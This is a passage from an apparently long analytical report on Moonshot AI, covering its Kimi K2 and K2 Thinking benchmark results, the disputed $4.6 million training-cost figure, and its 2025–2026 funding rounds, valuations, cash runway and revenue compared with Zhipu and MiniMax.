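These scores put K2 well ahead of DeepSeek-V3 in agent work and close to the leading American models of the time, though later models, including Moonshot's own K3, have since scored higher. However, Moonshot tested every model without extended reasoning, which left out what some of K2's competitors did best. It also took Claude's SWE-bench score from Anthropic's publications, so the two companies may have run that test differently. Moonshot admits in its release post, also titled *Kimi K2*, that on hard problems the model could write so much that its output was cut off before it finished.

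### K2 Thinking

On 6 November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, which added extended reasoning to K2. The model reasons, calls a tool such as a web search, and then reasons again using the result. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that it can make up to 200 to 300 successive tool calls without human help. In one example, the model solved a doctoral-level mathematics problem in 23 rounds of reasoning and tool use.

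A long chain of calls is only useful if errors don't accumulate. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake. The chance of getting through 300 calls is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the risk per call is 0.1%, the chance rises to 74%. To get through 300 calls, a model must therefore either make very few mistakes or notice and correct them. But Moonshot's number describes how long the model can keep going, not how often it succeeds at that length. It also matches the 300-step limit Moonshot set in its search tests.

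K2 Thinking scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with K2's 65.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 44.9%, nearly ten times K2's score, though it could search the web and run code and K2 could not. Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, because the exam's answers might be available there. Without the block, K2 Thinking scored 51.3%. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 on this exam was 35.2%, but that also included questions with images. GPT-5 scored 41.7% when Moonshot ran it on the text questions alone, so K2 Thinking's lead was about 3 points instead of 10.

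K2 Thinking also did well in outside testing. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis as finding that the model scored 93% on the telecom customer-service test, the highest score the firm had measured. Thorbecke (2025) noted in *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?* that by 17 November the model ranked second on the firm's overall index, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Later models have also passed these results.

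Ordinary users had a more mixed experience. Some complained that the model was slow and felt worse than its rankings suggested (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). One likely reason is that the chat version on Kimi's website had fewer tools and made fewer tool calls than the version Moonshot tested. Yang replied that the company had put performance first and would reduce the model's token use later.

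To make K2 Thinking cheaper to run, Moonshot had already stored the experts' parameters in half a byte each instead of two bytes, and trained the model to tolerate the loss of precision. This roughly doubled the speed at which it produced text.

### Did it cost $4.6 million to train?

Much of the excitement about K2 Thinking concerned its reported training cost. CNBC, citing one unnamed source, reported that the model had cost $4.6 million to train, but said it could not verify the figure. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) says the report made the model even more popular. Moonshot did not comment at first. Yang later said in a question session on Reddit that the figure was "not an official number", and that training costs were hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of them.

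Yang neither confirmed nor denied the amount, but it is close to the earlier estimate of a little over $4 million for K2's main training run. That estimate rises to about $4.3 million with the technical report's more exact count of 32.6 billion active parameters and the 460 billion tokens it lists for the final phases of training. The speed and the price are still assumptions. The calculation assumes that the H800 chips sustained 40% of a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is the peak for 16-bit arithmetic, which suits K2 because Moonshot decided against faster 8-bit calculations that might have harmed the model. At 30% of peak the cost would be about $5.8 million, and at 50% about $3.5 million. A rental price of $3 an hour instead of $2 would raise any of these figures by half.

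So $4.6 million is a believable cost for the main training run of K2, the July model, but harder to accept as the cost of K2 Thinking. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI's page accompanying the download, says the company built the new model from K2. If the $4.6 million covered all the training for both models, the main run would leave only a few hundred thousand dollars for all their reinforcement learning. If it covered only the additional training for K2 Thinking, the full cost would also include the cost of K2. CNBC's source may have given the cost of K2's main run, which was then attributed to K2 Thinking. The Decoder's summary of the CNBC report gives the figure as the cost of training "the Kimi K2 model".

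Under any of these readings, the figure leaves out most of what Moonshot spent to get the model. It excludes salaries, failed runs, test models, the rewriting of training text, the thousands of simulated tools and the cost of serving customers. If 300 employees cost the company $150,000 each a year, that alone would be $45 million, about ten times the supposed price of training. Kimi's advertising in October 2024 reportedly cost nearly six times as much as this training run.

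Still, based on this figure, a competitor with the right chips, a tested design and clean data could probably repeat K2's main run for a few million dollars. Moonshot's advantage therefore depended more on its staff and experiments than on having paid for one large run, and the company had published many of the results.

### Investors return

Moonshot was negotiating with investors before K2 Thinking came out. On 30 October 2025 Pandaily reported that the company was close to raising about $600 million at a pre-money valuation of $3.8 billion, with IDG Capital leading the round and Tencent, 5Y Capital and Today Capital likely to join. Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot was close to raising several hundred million dollars at a valuation of about $4 billion, and hoped to complete the round by the end of the year (summarised in *China AI unicorn Moonshot raising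 fresh funds at $4 bln valuation*, 2025).

K2 Thinking's success seems to have done little to raise Moonshot's valuation. The December round raised $500 million at a post-money valuation of $4.3 billion, so the pre-money valuation was $3.8 billion, the same figure Pandaily had reported a week before the model's release. This was only 15% above Moonshot's $3.3 billion valuation after its August 2024 round. The model and that autumn's growth in paying users and API revenue may still have helped the company close the deal. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI nears new funding* notes that Moonshot denied giving investors an IPO timetable, so an IPO did not yet appear to be part of the offer.

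## The Series C of 31 December 2025: terms, letter and cash

Moonshot raised $500 million at a $4.3 billion valuation. IDG Capital invested $150 million, and other investors, including Alibaba, Tencent and Wang Huiwen, supplied the rest.

The round was $100 million smaller than the one Pandaily had described in October, at the same pre-money valuation of $3.8 billion. Two firms expected to take part, 5Y Capital and Today Capital, are missing from the published lists of investors, though those lists may be incomplete. TechNode (2026) names 5Y, under its Chinese name Wuyuan, as one of four co-leaders of Moonshot's next round, in February.

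### What Yang wrote and what unnamed sources added

LatePost had two kinds of source for its report, Yang's letter to staff and people who spoke without giving their names. English-language outlets often mixed them up. The most likely division is this:

| Claim | Origin |
|---|---|
| Moonshot raised $500 million, and investors offered considerably more | Yang's letter |
| It held more than 10 billion yuan in cash | Yang's letter |
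| Paying users and overseas API revenue were growing fast | Yang's letter |
| It was in no hurry to list | Yang's letter, and at least one unnamed source |
| IDG led the round with $150 million | Unnamed sources |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Wang Huiwen bought more shares | Unnamed sources |
| The post-money valuation was $4.3 billion | Probably unnamed sources |

The last row is uncertain because TMTPost's *China's Kimi Completes $500 Mln Funding Round* (2025) attributes the valuation to Yang, but that article has mistakes elsewhere. It dates his statement to a Tuesday, although 31 December 2025 was a Wednesday, and its headline gives the company's cash as "$14 Bln Yuan", which confuses 10 billion yuan with $1.4 billion. Pandaily gives the valuation right after the details it credits to unnamed sources. The figure is probably right, since it equals October's $3.8 billion plus the $500 million.

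Outlets also gave different sources for the claim that Moonshot had ruled out a quick IPO. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* cites an insider and TechNode cites "sources", whereas Caixin and The Star cite the letter. Wallstreetcn's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值* (July 2026) quotes the letter in Chinese, including Yang's statement that Moonshot was in no hurry to list because it could raise more from private investors. There was probably an insider as well, since MEXC's *Dark Side of the Moon Lands $500M Series C Led by IDG*, a cryptocurrency exchange's summary of LatePost's article, also refers to a source close to the company.

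Neither kind of source is independent of Moonshot. Yang could hardly have invented a round that his investors knew about, but he was writing to encourage about 300 employees when two of Moonshot's best-known competitors were about to go public. He could also choose which growth figures to mention.

### Who owned what afterwards

The new money bought these shares of the company:

all new shares = $500 million ÷ $4.3 billion ≈ 11.6%

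IDG's new shares = $150 million ÷ $4.3 billion ≈ 3.5%

The other participants bought the remaining 8.1%. These percentages exclude shares the investors already held. IDG, for example, owned more than 3.5% because it had also bought shares in Moonshot's first round in 2023.

Shareholders who bought nothing in the Series C kept 3.8 ÷ 4.3, or about 88%, of their previous percentage. A 10% stake became 8.8%.

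Alibaba had the most to lose from dilution because it owned about 36% of Moonshot in March 2024. If it had bought no more shares, the August 2024 round would have reduced its stake to about 33% and the Series C to about 29%. To stay at 33%, Alibaba would have had to buy a third of the new Series C shares for around $165 million, more than IDG, the lead investor, paid. Lead investors usually put in the most money, so Alibaba's stake probably fell slightly even though it took part.

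The share price rose much less than the headline valuations suggest. Moonshot was worth $3.3 billion after the August 2024 round and $4.3 billion after the Series C, an increase of 30%, but half of that increase was the new $500 million. Leaving that money out gives the rise in the price per share:

$3.8 billion ÷ $3.3 billion ≈ 1.15

An investor who bought in August 2024 had made about 15% on paper in sixteen months, or 11% a year. The price had risen by 20% in the six months between February and August 2024.

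Even 15% may be slightly too high, because the calculation assumes that Moonshot issued no other shares between the two rounds. Start-ups often issue shares or options to staff. If this had increased Moonshot's total number of shares by 5%, the $3.8 billion would have been divided among more shares, and each would have gained only about 10%.

### What the money was for

Yang planned to spend the money on more chips and faster development of K3. He also promised staff better incentives and named Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as the company to match.

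Yang's technical target for K3 concerned pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, build on it. TechNode reported that Moonshot wanted K3 to match the world's leading models by 2026, while according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article, the company was aiming for "global leadership" in pre-training. TechNode's version is more believable because Yang's comparison with Anthropic was also about catching up.

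More chips alone would not achieve this. In a question session on Reddit on 29 January 2026, Yang said that the supply of high-quality text was growing more slowly than computing power, so predicting the next token of internet text brought diminishing returns. Cheng, in *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*, reports that he suggested other uses for the extra computation, such as having many agents work on parts of a task in parallel. This is in some tension with the letter but does not contradict it, because a company that is behind in pre-training can still gain from catching up, even if each further improvement takes more computation than the last. Moonshot did, however, need to use part of its new computing power for experiments and other kinds of training.

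Cheng reports that Moonshot's managers like to tell staff that the company has about 1% of the computing resources of its larger rivals. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for K2, the whole $500 million would rent about 28,500 chips for a year.

Staff incentives cost much less than chips. An extra $100,000 a year for each of 300 employees would come to $30 million, or 6% of the round. Moonshot had reason to offer incentives because it was private, so its employees could not sell any shares they held on an exchange. Staff at Zhipu and MiniMax could sell theirs once their companies had listed and any ban on early sales had ended.

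The digest attached to Caixin's article also mentions commercialisation and revenue growth. In early December, Zhang Yutong, by then Moonshot's president, had explained which customers the company wanted. According to Cheng, she said that when competing with much larger companies, "We deliberately control our business boundaries." Moonshot would concentrate on models, agents and complicated work such as in-depth research, data analysis, presentations and building websites. People who need these tools for their jobs are more likely to pay than people who want to chat, and Moonshot had already found in 2024 that attracting chat users was expensive.

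### How fast was Moonshot growing?

Yang's letter gave two growth figures. The number of paying users was rising by 170% a month, and overseas API revenue had risen about fourfold. The Star gives the period for both as September to November 2025. Other outlets changed or dropped the dates:

| Outlet | Paying users | API revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The Star | Up 170% a month, September to November | Overseas, fourfold from September to November |
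| The Decoder | Up 170% a month, no period | Not mentioned |
| TechNode | Up 170% a month, no period | Fourfold since November |
| Cheng | Up more than 170% a month, both in China and abroad | Overseas, fourfold since November |
| SiliconANGLE | Up 170% in total since K2 Thinking's launch | Overseas revenue up almost fourfold since the launch |

The Star's dates make the most sense. Moonshot would not yet have had complete December figures on 31 December, so November was the last full month it could compare with earlier ones.

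Growth of 170% multiplies a total by 2.7. Two such increases, from September to October and from October to November, multiply it by about 7.3. If the first increase was from August to September, there were three, and the total grew almost twentyfold. In the version in SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI, one of China’s leading ‘AI Tigers,’ raises $500M* (2026), the total grew only 2.7-fold.

The monthly rate could also be an average of very uneven months. If paying users grew by 320% in October and 20% in November, the simple average would be 170%, but the total would have multiplied by about 5 (4.2 × 1.2), not the 7.3 that two months of 170% growth would give.

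None of this shows how many paying users Moonshot had, because the letter, as reported, did not give a starting number. The number was probably small, since Yang was measuring growth from about the time Moonshot first asked Kimi users to pay for these services. The Decoder reports that Moonshot introduced a subscription in September 2025, the first month of the period, while Cheng writes that it began charging for K2 in October. At the reported rate, 10,000 subscribers would have become 73,000 by November and 1.5 billion ten months later, more than the population of China, so the rate had to fall quickly.

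The API figure is less striking but probably a better sign of demand, since developers had been able to pay for K2 since its release in July. A fourfold rise over two months is an average doubling each month. K2 Thinking, which several outlets credit for the rise, came out on 6 November and was on sale for only the last 25 days of the period, so it cannot explain any growth between September and October. Either the original K2 was already gaining customers abroad, or nearly all the growth came in November.

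The figure also covers only part of the business. Moonshot told investors in early 2026 that its overseas revenue had overtaken its domestic revenue, so most revenue probably still came from China in autumn 2025. If overseas API customers provided 20% of revenue in September and everything else stayed the same, quadrupling their spending would have raised total revenue by 60%.

TechNode reported on 24 February 2026 that K2.5, the model Moonshot released on 27 January, had earned more in 20 days than the company had earned in all of 2025. By 30 March Moonshot's annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Twenty days at that rate comes to about $5.5 million, so Moonshot's 2025 revenue was probably lower than that, unless February was a better month than March. Even twice that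 amount would have been less than 1% of Moonshot's cash.

### Ten billion yuan and how long it would last

Wallstreetcn quotes Yang as writing that Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan in cash. Most outlets convert this to $1.4 billion and TechNode to $1.37 billion, using different exchange rates. No published accounts support the figure. It could include short-term investments quickly convertible to cash, and possibly money that Series C investors had promised but not yet paid.

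Estimates of Moonshot's runway, meaning how long this money would last, range from 24 months to about six years. The longer estimate starts with the money Moonshot had raised. The Series C and the earlier rounds of known size add up to about $2 billion, or 14.3 billion yuan. The rest of the calculation is short:

money spent = 14.3 billion − 10 billion = 4.3 billion yuan

spending per year = 4.3 billion ÷ 2.75 years ≈ 1.6 billion yuan

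runway = 10 billion ÷ 1.6 billion ≈ 6 years

However, the 14.3 billion yuan includes Alibaba's cloud credits. If these were worth $380 million, or 2.7 billion yuan, Moonshot had received only 11.6 billion yuan in cash. It would then have spent 1.6 billion yuan of cash since March 2023, or about 0.6 billion a year, and the remaining 10 billion would last 17 years at that rate.

That answer is wrong as a forecast, because once the credits ran out, Moonshot would have to buy the computing they had covered with cash. Counting the credits as money spent, as the six-year estimate does, is more sensible, but it is accurate only if Moonshot had used all of them by the end of 2025. If any were left, Moonshot had spent less than 4.3 billion yuan.

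The cash-only calculation still helps check Yang's figure. Moonshot reportedly spent 199 million yuan on advertising in October 2024. Five such months would have cost about 1 billion yuan. One year's pay for 300 employees, at the $150,000 each assumed earlier, adds roughly 320 million yuan. That leaves less than 300 million yuan for two more years of salaries (though the company was smaller then), other advertising and any computing the credits did not cover.

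This is tight but does not disprove the figure. October 2024 may have been an unusually expensive month, and Moonshot had probably raised more than the disclosed minimum. Yang said in October 2023 that investors had put in nearly 2 billion yuan, about half a billion yuan more than the $200 million counted for the angel round. The later rounds were also reported as "more than" $1 billion and "more than" $300 million. The spending estimate is the difference between two much larger amounts, so a small change in either changes it a lot. If Moonshot had raised 5% more than 14.3 billion yuan, it would have spent 17% more than the estimate.

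A bigger weakness of the six-year estimate is that it assumes Moonshot's future spending will match its past average. That average includes most of 2023, when the company was small and had only just released a chatbot. Yang had told his staff that the company would buy more computing power, train a larger model and pay people better.

The 24-month estimate requires Moonshot to spend 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) a year, roughly three times the past average, counting credits. K3's main training run would not account for the increase. K2's run cost perhaps $4.3 million by the earlier estimate, so even a run with ten times as much computation would cost $43 million at the same prices, which is about 300 million yuan, or 3% of the reserve. To spend 5 billion a year, Moonshot would have to spend far more on experiments and on serving customers, or buy large numbers of chips instead of renting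 them.

Annualised revenue of $100 million is about 700 million yuan. If half of that remained after the cost of running the models, it would extend a 24-month runway by only about two months. Revenue hardly affected the estimate for 2025 and would have had to grow well beyond the March 2026 level to lengthen the runway substantially.

| Assumption | Cash used per year (billion yuan) | Runway |
|---|---|---|
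| Past cash spending only, credits left out | 0.6 | 17 years |
| Past spending with credits included | 1.6 | 6 years |
| Twice that amount | 3.2 | 3 years |
| Spending implied by the 24-month estimate | 5.0 | 2 years |
| The same, with $100 million of revenue, half of it left after serving costs | 4.6 | 26 months |

Given Yang's plans, Moonshot's cash would more realistically last two to three years than six. By late February 2026 the company was already about to raise more than $700 million, enough for another year even if it spent 5 billion yuan a year.

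### Was the round a lifeline?

A sceptic could see the Series C as a rescue by investors who already had too much at stake to let Moonshot fail. Kimi had lost many of its users during 2025, and two rivals were about to go public. Every investor named in the reports, including IDG, already owned shares. Existing shareholders have a reason to support a higher price than in the previous round, because a lower one would force them to write down their holdings. The price increase of 15% in sixteen months is about what such investors might agree on if no outsider were competing to invest.

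Alibaba had another reason to invest, since it was Moonshot's cloud supplier and Moonshot was likely to use some of the money to pay it for computing.

Yang's description of the round as oversubscribed does not fully resolve this. Pandaily and TechNode both attribute the extra demand to existing backers. Moonshot also did not use that demand to raise more money or get a higher price than Pandaily had reported in October. It may have preferred to sell fewer shares at a price it considered low, or it may have agreed on the price before K2 Thinking attracted attention.

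The cash figures are the best evidence that the round was not a rescue. If the reserve of 10 billion yuan included the full $500 million, Moonshot would still have had about 6.4 billion yuan, or $900 million, without the round. That would have lasted more than 15 months even if the company used 5 billion yuan a year, and four years at its past average rate. Companies that need rescuing usually have weeks or months of cash left. The reserve figure is Yang's and is unaudited, but it would have to be too high by several billion yuan for Moonshot to have been in immediate danger.

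Moonshot's technology was also doing better than its chatbot. The Star reported that in December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluated K2 Thinking and cited the company as evidence of the "growing depth" of Chinese AI. So investors had reasons to buy other than protecting an old investment.

The February round supports this view, but less strongly than its size suggests. It exceeded its target only weeks after the Series C closed, and investors rarely rush to put more money into a company they have just had to rescue. But Alibaba and Tencent were among the lead investors, so much of the demand came from existing shareholders. The February investors had also seen sales of K2.5, which came out at least four weeks after the Series C investors agreed their price.

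## Staying private while rivals listed, January to June 2026

In his letter, Yang Zhilin argued that Moonshot could raise more from private investors than from an IPO, and that its last two rounds, just over $300 million in August 2024 and the $500 million Series C, had already brought in more than most IPOs do. The comparison with most IPOs is plausible because most are small, but within nine days of the letter, Zhipu had raised about $555 million and MiniMax $619 million in Hong Kong IPOs, each more than the Series C.

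A listing also forces a company to publish its accounts. Moonshot has kept its own private, so the prospectuses its two rivals had to issue before selling shares are the best guide to what a business like Moonshot's earns and spends.

### What the rivals raised and what they were losing

Zhipu began trading on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day. Both listed under Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's rules, which admits specialist technology companies that fail its ordinary financial tests. Zhipu sold just over 37 million shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.16 billion, according to the South China Morning Post. The sale raised HK$4.35 billion (Mo and Chen, *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*). MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165 each (The Star, *MiniMax shares double in IPO debut*, 2026). Its later market value implies a valuation of about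 HK$50 billion at that price.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot (Series C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $555 million | $619 million | $500 million |
| Valuation including that money | $6.6 billion | About $6.4 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 8.5% | About 10% | 11.6% |
| Reserves before the sale | $1.3 billion (October 2025) | $1.05 billion (September 2025) | About $0.9 billion (estimate) |
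| Cash used per month | $47 million | $28 million | Undisclosed |
| Revenue in 2025 | $27 million in six months | $53 million in nine months | Probably under $10 million in the full year |
| Adjusted net loss in 2025 | $250 million in six months | $186 million in nine months | Undisclosed |

Moonshot therefore sold a larger stake for less money. It also had much less revenue, according to an estimate based on K2.5's first 20 days of sales, so public investors might not have offered it the price its rivals got in January.

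The 8.9 billion yuan in October reserves reported in Zhipu AI's prospectus makes the company look better funded than it was, because it includes bank facilities, which are loans available to draw on. Four months earlier, Zhipu's current assets totaled only 3.7 billion yuan, so much of the October figure was probably either borrowing capacity or money from a late private round. If Zhipu spent 327 million yuan a month, the reserves would have lasted 27 months without the IPO.

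MiniMax reported a net loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025, but $313 million of that involved no spending. Its investors held preferred shares that they could ask the company to buy back, so MiniMax recorded these shares as a debt, which grew as the company became more valuable. The shares became ordinary shares when MiniMax listed, so they no longer produce such losses. The adjusted losses in the table exclude the $313 million. Moonshot's valuation rose much faster than MiniMax's had, so its first published accounts may contain a very large loss of the same kind.

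Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* gives the company's average monthly cash use as about $280 million, which can't be right. MiniMax's prospectus gives its cash use as $260.7 million for the whole of 2024 and about $549 million from 2022 to September 2025. The company expected to use $27.9 million a month in 2025, so the $280 million figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. At the correct rate, MiniMax's reserves of $1,046 million at the end of September 2025 would have lasted 37 months, rather than less than four.

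Yin Qi, the chairman of rival StepFun, said that a company needs to spend 3 to 5 billion yuan ($420 million to $700 million) a year just to keep its base models competitive. Zhipu's spending rate of 3.9 billion yuan a year is within that range, but MiniMax's rate of about $335 million is below it. By Yin's estimate, Moonshot's $500 million Series C would pay for roughly one year of this spending.

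Not every Chinese start-up could share Yang's view of private money. A January commentary on Stockopedia argued that Zhipu and MiniMax had gone public unusually early because venture funding was scarce. Moonshot had Alibaba, Tencent and IDG ready to buy more shares, but a company without such backers might have found it easier to raise $500 million through an IPO.

### How the listings changed Moonshot's price

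MiniMax's shares rose 109% on their first day of trading. Zhipu had a quieter debut, but by 12 January it was worth more than HK$90 billion and MiniMax more than HK$120 billion, Caixin reported in *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026). By mid-February both stocks had at least quadrupled from their IPO prices.

Investors usually have little information for pricing a private company, so they look for a similar listed one. Until January 2026, no Chinese company whose main business was developing large language models was listed. After two went public, their market values became what one source called a "valuation anchor", according to Cheng, in *Moonshot AI sparks investor frenzy as Z.ai and MiniMax reset valuation benchmarks*. (The article's English version gives Moonshot's valuation as $100 billion, a mistranslation of $10 billion.) Wallstreetcn's *Kimi's valuation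 jumped by $500 million in a month* (2026) also reports that investors quickly reassessed Moonshot after seeing the two stocks trade.

The table below compares each valuation reported for Moonshot with the average value of its two rivals at about the same time.

| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot | Moonshot as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO prices | $6.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $4.3 billion | 66% |
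| Mid-January | $11.5 billion | $15.4 billion | $4.8 billion | 36% |
| 17 February | $28 billion | $33 billion | $10 billion | 33% |
| 6 May | $53 billion | $32 billion | $20 billion | 47% |

Moonshot's valuation lagged far behind its rivals' in January, then kept pace at about a third of their average. Between January and February all three companies roughly doubled in value, which suggests that the stock market drove most of the increase. But from February to May, MiniMax's value hardly changed while Zhipu's nearly doubled and Moonshot's doubled, so investors must have been looking at something besides a general rise in the sector.

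### Which of Moonshot's rounds can be confirmed?

Nearly everything known about Moonshot's next rounds comes from people who would not give their names, and their accounts conflict.

On 19 January CNBC reported that a new round at $4.8 billion was about to close (SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot AI to close on another massive funding round*, 2026). It is unclear from summaries of the report whether that figure included the new money, but it probably did not. If it included $700 million of new investment, the company would have been worth $4.1 billion before the round, less than its $4.3 billion valuation after the Series C. Investors were competing for shares, so they were unlikely to get a discount.

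By 17 February, Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital had committed more than $700 million, according to Bloomberg's *China AI startup Moonshot targets US$10 bil valuation*. This amount is fairly firm, since CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026) puts the last two rounds together at more than $1.2 billion, which is consistent with $500 million plus $700 million. Cheng writes that the $500 million round "quickly expanded" to $700 million, which suggests that the larger sum includes the smaller, but the other accounts treat them as separate.

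The valuation at which the existing backers invested the $700 million is less certain. In February Bloomberg described $10 billion as the target for an expansion of the round, for which talks had begun in late January. That suggests the backers had invested at a lower valuation, perhaps the $4.8 billion reported earlier. Cheng's source also said that investors who had missed the previous round were behind the more expensive one. But in March Bloomberg reported that the backers had bought at a $10 billion valuation, according to Catenaa's *Moonshot AI To Raise Another $1Bn To Take Valution To $18Bn* (2026). The February accounts are more detailed and closer to the event, so the lower valuation seems a little more likely.

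On 14 March, Bloomberg's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation* reported another target of up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. Moonshot may never have held a separate round at this price. On 6 May, CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026) reported the next deal, which valued the company at $18 billion before the $2 billion investment and $20 billion after it. The simplest explanation is that Moonshot kept the March price and found investors for twice as much money.

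| Period | Amount | Valuation | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion post-money | Amount firm, valuation probably right |
| January 2026 | Undisclosed | $4.8 billion, probably pre-money | Unnamed sources; probably the same round as the next row |
| February | Over $700 million | $4.8 billion or $10 billion | Amount fairly firm, price disputed |
| February to March | Perhaps $700 million more | $10–12 billion | A reported target; may not have closed |
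| March | Up to $1 billion | $18 billion | A target; probably became the May round |
| May to June | $2 billion | $20 billion post-money | Firm, apart from the closing date |

The last row has the best support. Meituan's investment fund Longzhu led the round. HF Capital, the deal's financial adviser, gave the $20 billion valuation in a post on the messaging app WeChat and later removed the details, as Jiang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies*. HF Capital dated the round to May, but Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) described it on 8 June as "on the verge of closing", and TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* said on 30 June that it had recently closed. Moonshot and its investors probably agreed the terms in May and completed the payments in June.

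Two Chinese lists of Moonshot's funding rounds call for caution. DoNews' *半年估值暴涨近7倍，月之暗面再启20亿美元融资* (2026) lists $500 million rounds in December and January and $700 million rounds in February and March. The January entry is almost certainly the Series C counted twice. DoNews also puts the total for five completed rounds at nearly $6 billion, although its figures add up to $4.4 billion. IT之家's *月之暗面Kimi将以投前500亿美元估值洽谈IPO前最后一轮融资，有望最快6个月内赴港上市* (2026) places rounds of $500 million, $700 million and $700 million all in January and February.

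Both lists include a second $700 million, which might be the expansion at $10–12 billion. Cheng reported that existing backer Gaorong Capital and new investor Cathay Capital might join that expansion. Counting each confirmed sum once, Moonshot raised about $3.2 billion from December to June. If the second $700 million was also raised, the total was $3.9 billion.

### Did Yang's argument hold up?

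Moonshot raised at least $2.7 billion privately in the first half of 2026, more than twice what Zhipu and MiniMax raised in their IPOs combined.

Raising it in stages also saved Moonshot's existing shareholders a good deal. If the company had sold $2.7 billion of shares at January's price of $4.8 billion, the new investors would have owned 36% of it:

2.7 ÷ (4.8 + 2.7) = 36%

The February investors received between 7% and 13% of the company, depending on which price is correct, and the May investors received 10%. Together the two rounds reduced other shareholders' stakes by 16% to 21%. Cheng reports that Moonshot and StepFun had both been raising money in this rolling way since mid-2025. This works well while prices rise, but a company that raises only what it needs for the next few months is in trouble if they fall.

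Yang's comparison leaves out that a listed company can sell shares more than once. In June Zhipu announced a plan to raise 15 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion, on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies (Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion*, 2026). MiniMax had announced its own Shanghai plan on 31 May. According to TMTPost's *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*, Zhipu had a market value of HK$579.6 billion, or about $74 billion, on 5 June. At that price, Zhipu could raise $2.2 billion by selling only 3% of the company, whereas Moonshot had just sold 10% for slightly less. These were still plans, and Moonshot already had commitments for its money, but by then the public market was offering much better terms.

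The Zhipu and MiniMax listings also contributed to Moonshot's success. Private investors were willing to pay more for shares in Moonshot because the listings gave them public valuations to compare it with, and because they expected to sell their own shares on the same exchange one day.

Yang's position then softened. By 26 March, less than three months after his letter, Moonshot was in early talks with the investment banks CICC and Goldman Sachs about a Hong Kong listing, according to Wallstreetcn's *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion* (2026). The talks were consistent with the letter, in which he had said only that the company was in no hurry. A listing would also have to wait for matters such as the arbitration over Recurrent AI. By late March Moonshot also had revenue, which it had lacked in December.

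### K2.5, K2.6 and the growth in revenue

Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January. It built on K2, adding the ability to read images and video, and could split a large task among up to 100 agents working at once, one of the uses for extra computation that Yang talked about that week. In February Bloomberg reported that K2.5 ranked second among open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's tests, behind Zhipu's new GLM-5. It was also among the most-used models, well ahead of DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

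The OpenRouter ranking is probably the more useful of the two for judging the business, because developers on the service pay for what they use and can switch models easily. But it covers only one sales channel, and most large companies buy directly from a model maker or through a cloud provider. In February, Bloomberg still considered Moonshot commercially behind Zhipu and MiniMax.

Moonshot had some luck with its timing. An open-source agent called OpenClaw became very popular early in the year, and in mid-February Moonshot began hosting it for paying users, who could then use far more tokens than in a chat.

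K2.6 followed in April. DoNews reports that it matched or beat GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests, which would put an open-weight model level with some of the best closed models of that spring. Those tests could have been chosen because they favoured K2.6, and newer models have since passed all four models. DoNews also says Moonshot sold its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and through coding tools such as Cursor and Cline. This meant a developer in Europe or the United States could use Kimi without dealing with a Chinese company.

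Moonshot's business had changed since 2024, when it bought advertisements for a free Chinese chatbot. Its overseas revenue overtook domestic revenue in February 2026, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. TMTPost reported that API revenue made up more than 70% of the total by June.

Wang Xinyu, a partner at Meituan Longzhu, said that Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March and $200 million in April (TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year*, 2026). Moonshot told prospective investors that it passed $300 million in mid-June. Wang's fund had just led a funding round, so he had an interest in presenting the company well, and no published accounts confirm any of the three figures.

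Moonshot's actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was probably below $100 million, because the annualised figures multiply one month's revenue by twelve. Annualised revenue of $300 million means about $25 million in one month. March's figure works out at $8.3 million and April's at $16.7 million.

Whether growth slowed depends on when revenue reached the $200 million rate. If that was in April, the first extra $100 million took one to two months and the next about two, so percentage growth was slowing. IT之家 dates it to May, which would make the second step faster and mean that growth had barely slowed or may even have picked up. April is more likely, because Wang is closer to the company and Sacra gives the same month, so growth was probably slowing.

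### What multiple of revenue did investors pay?

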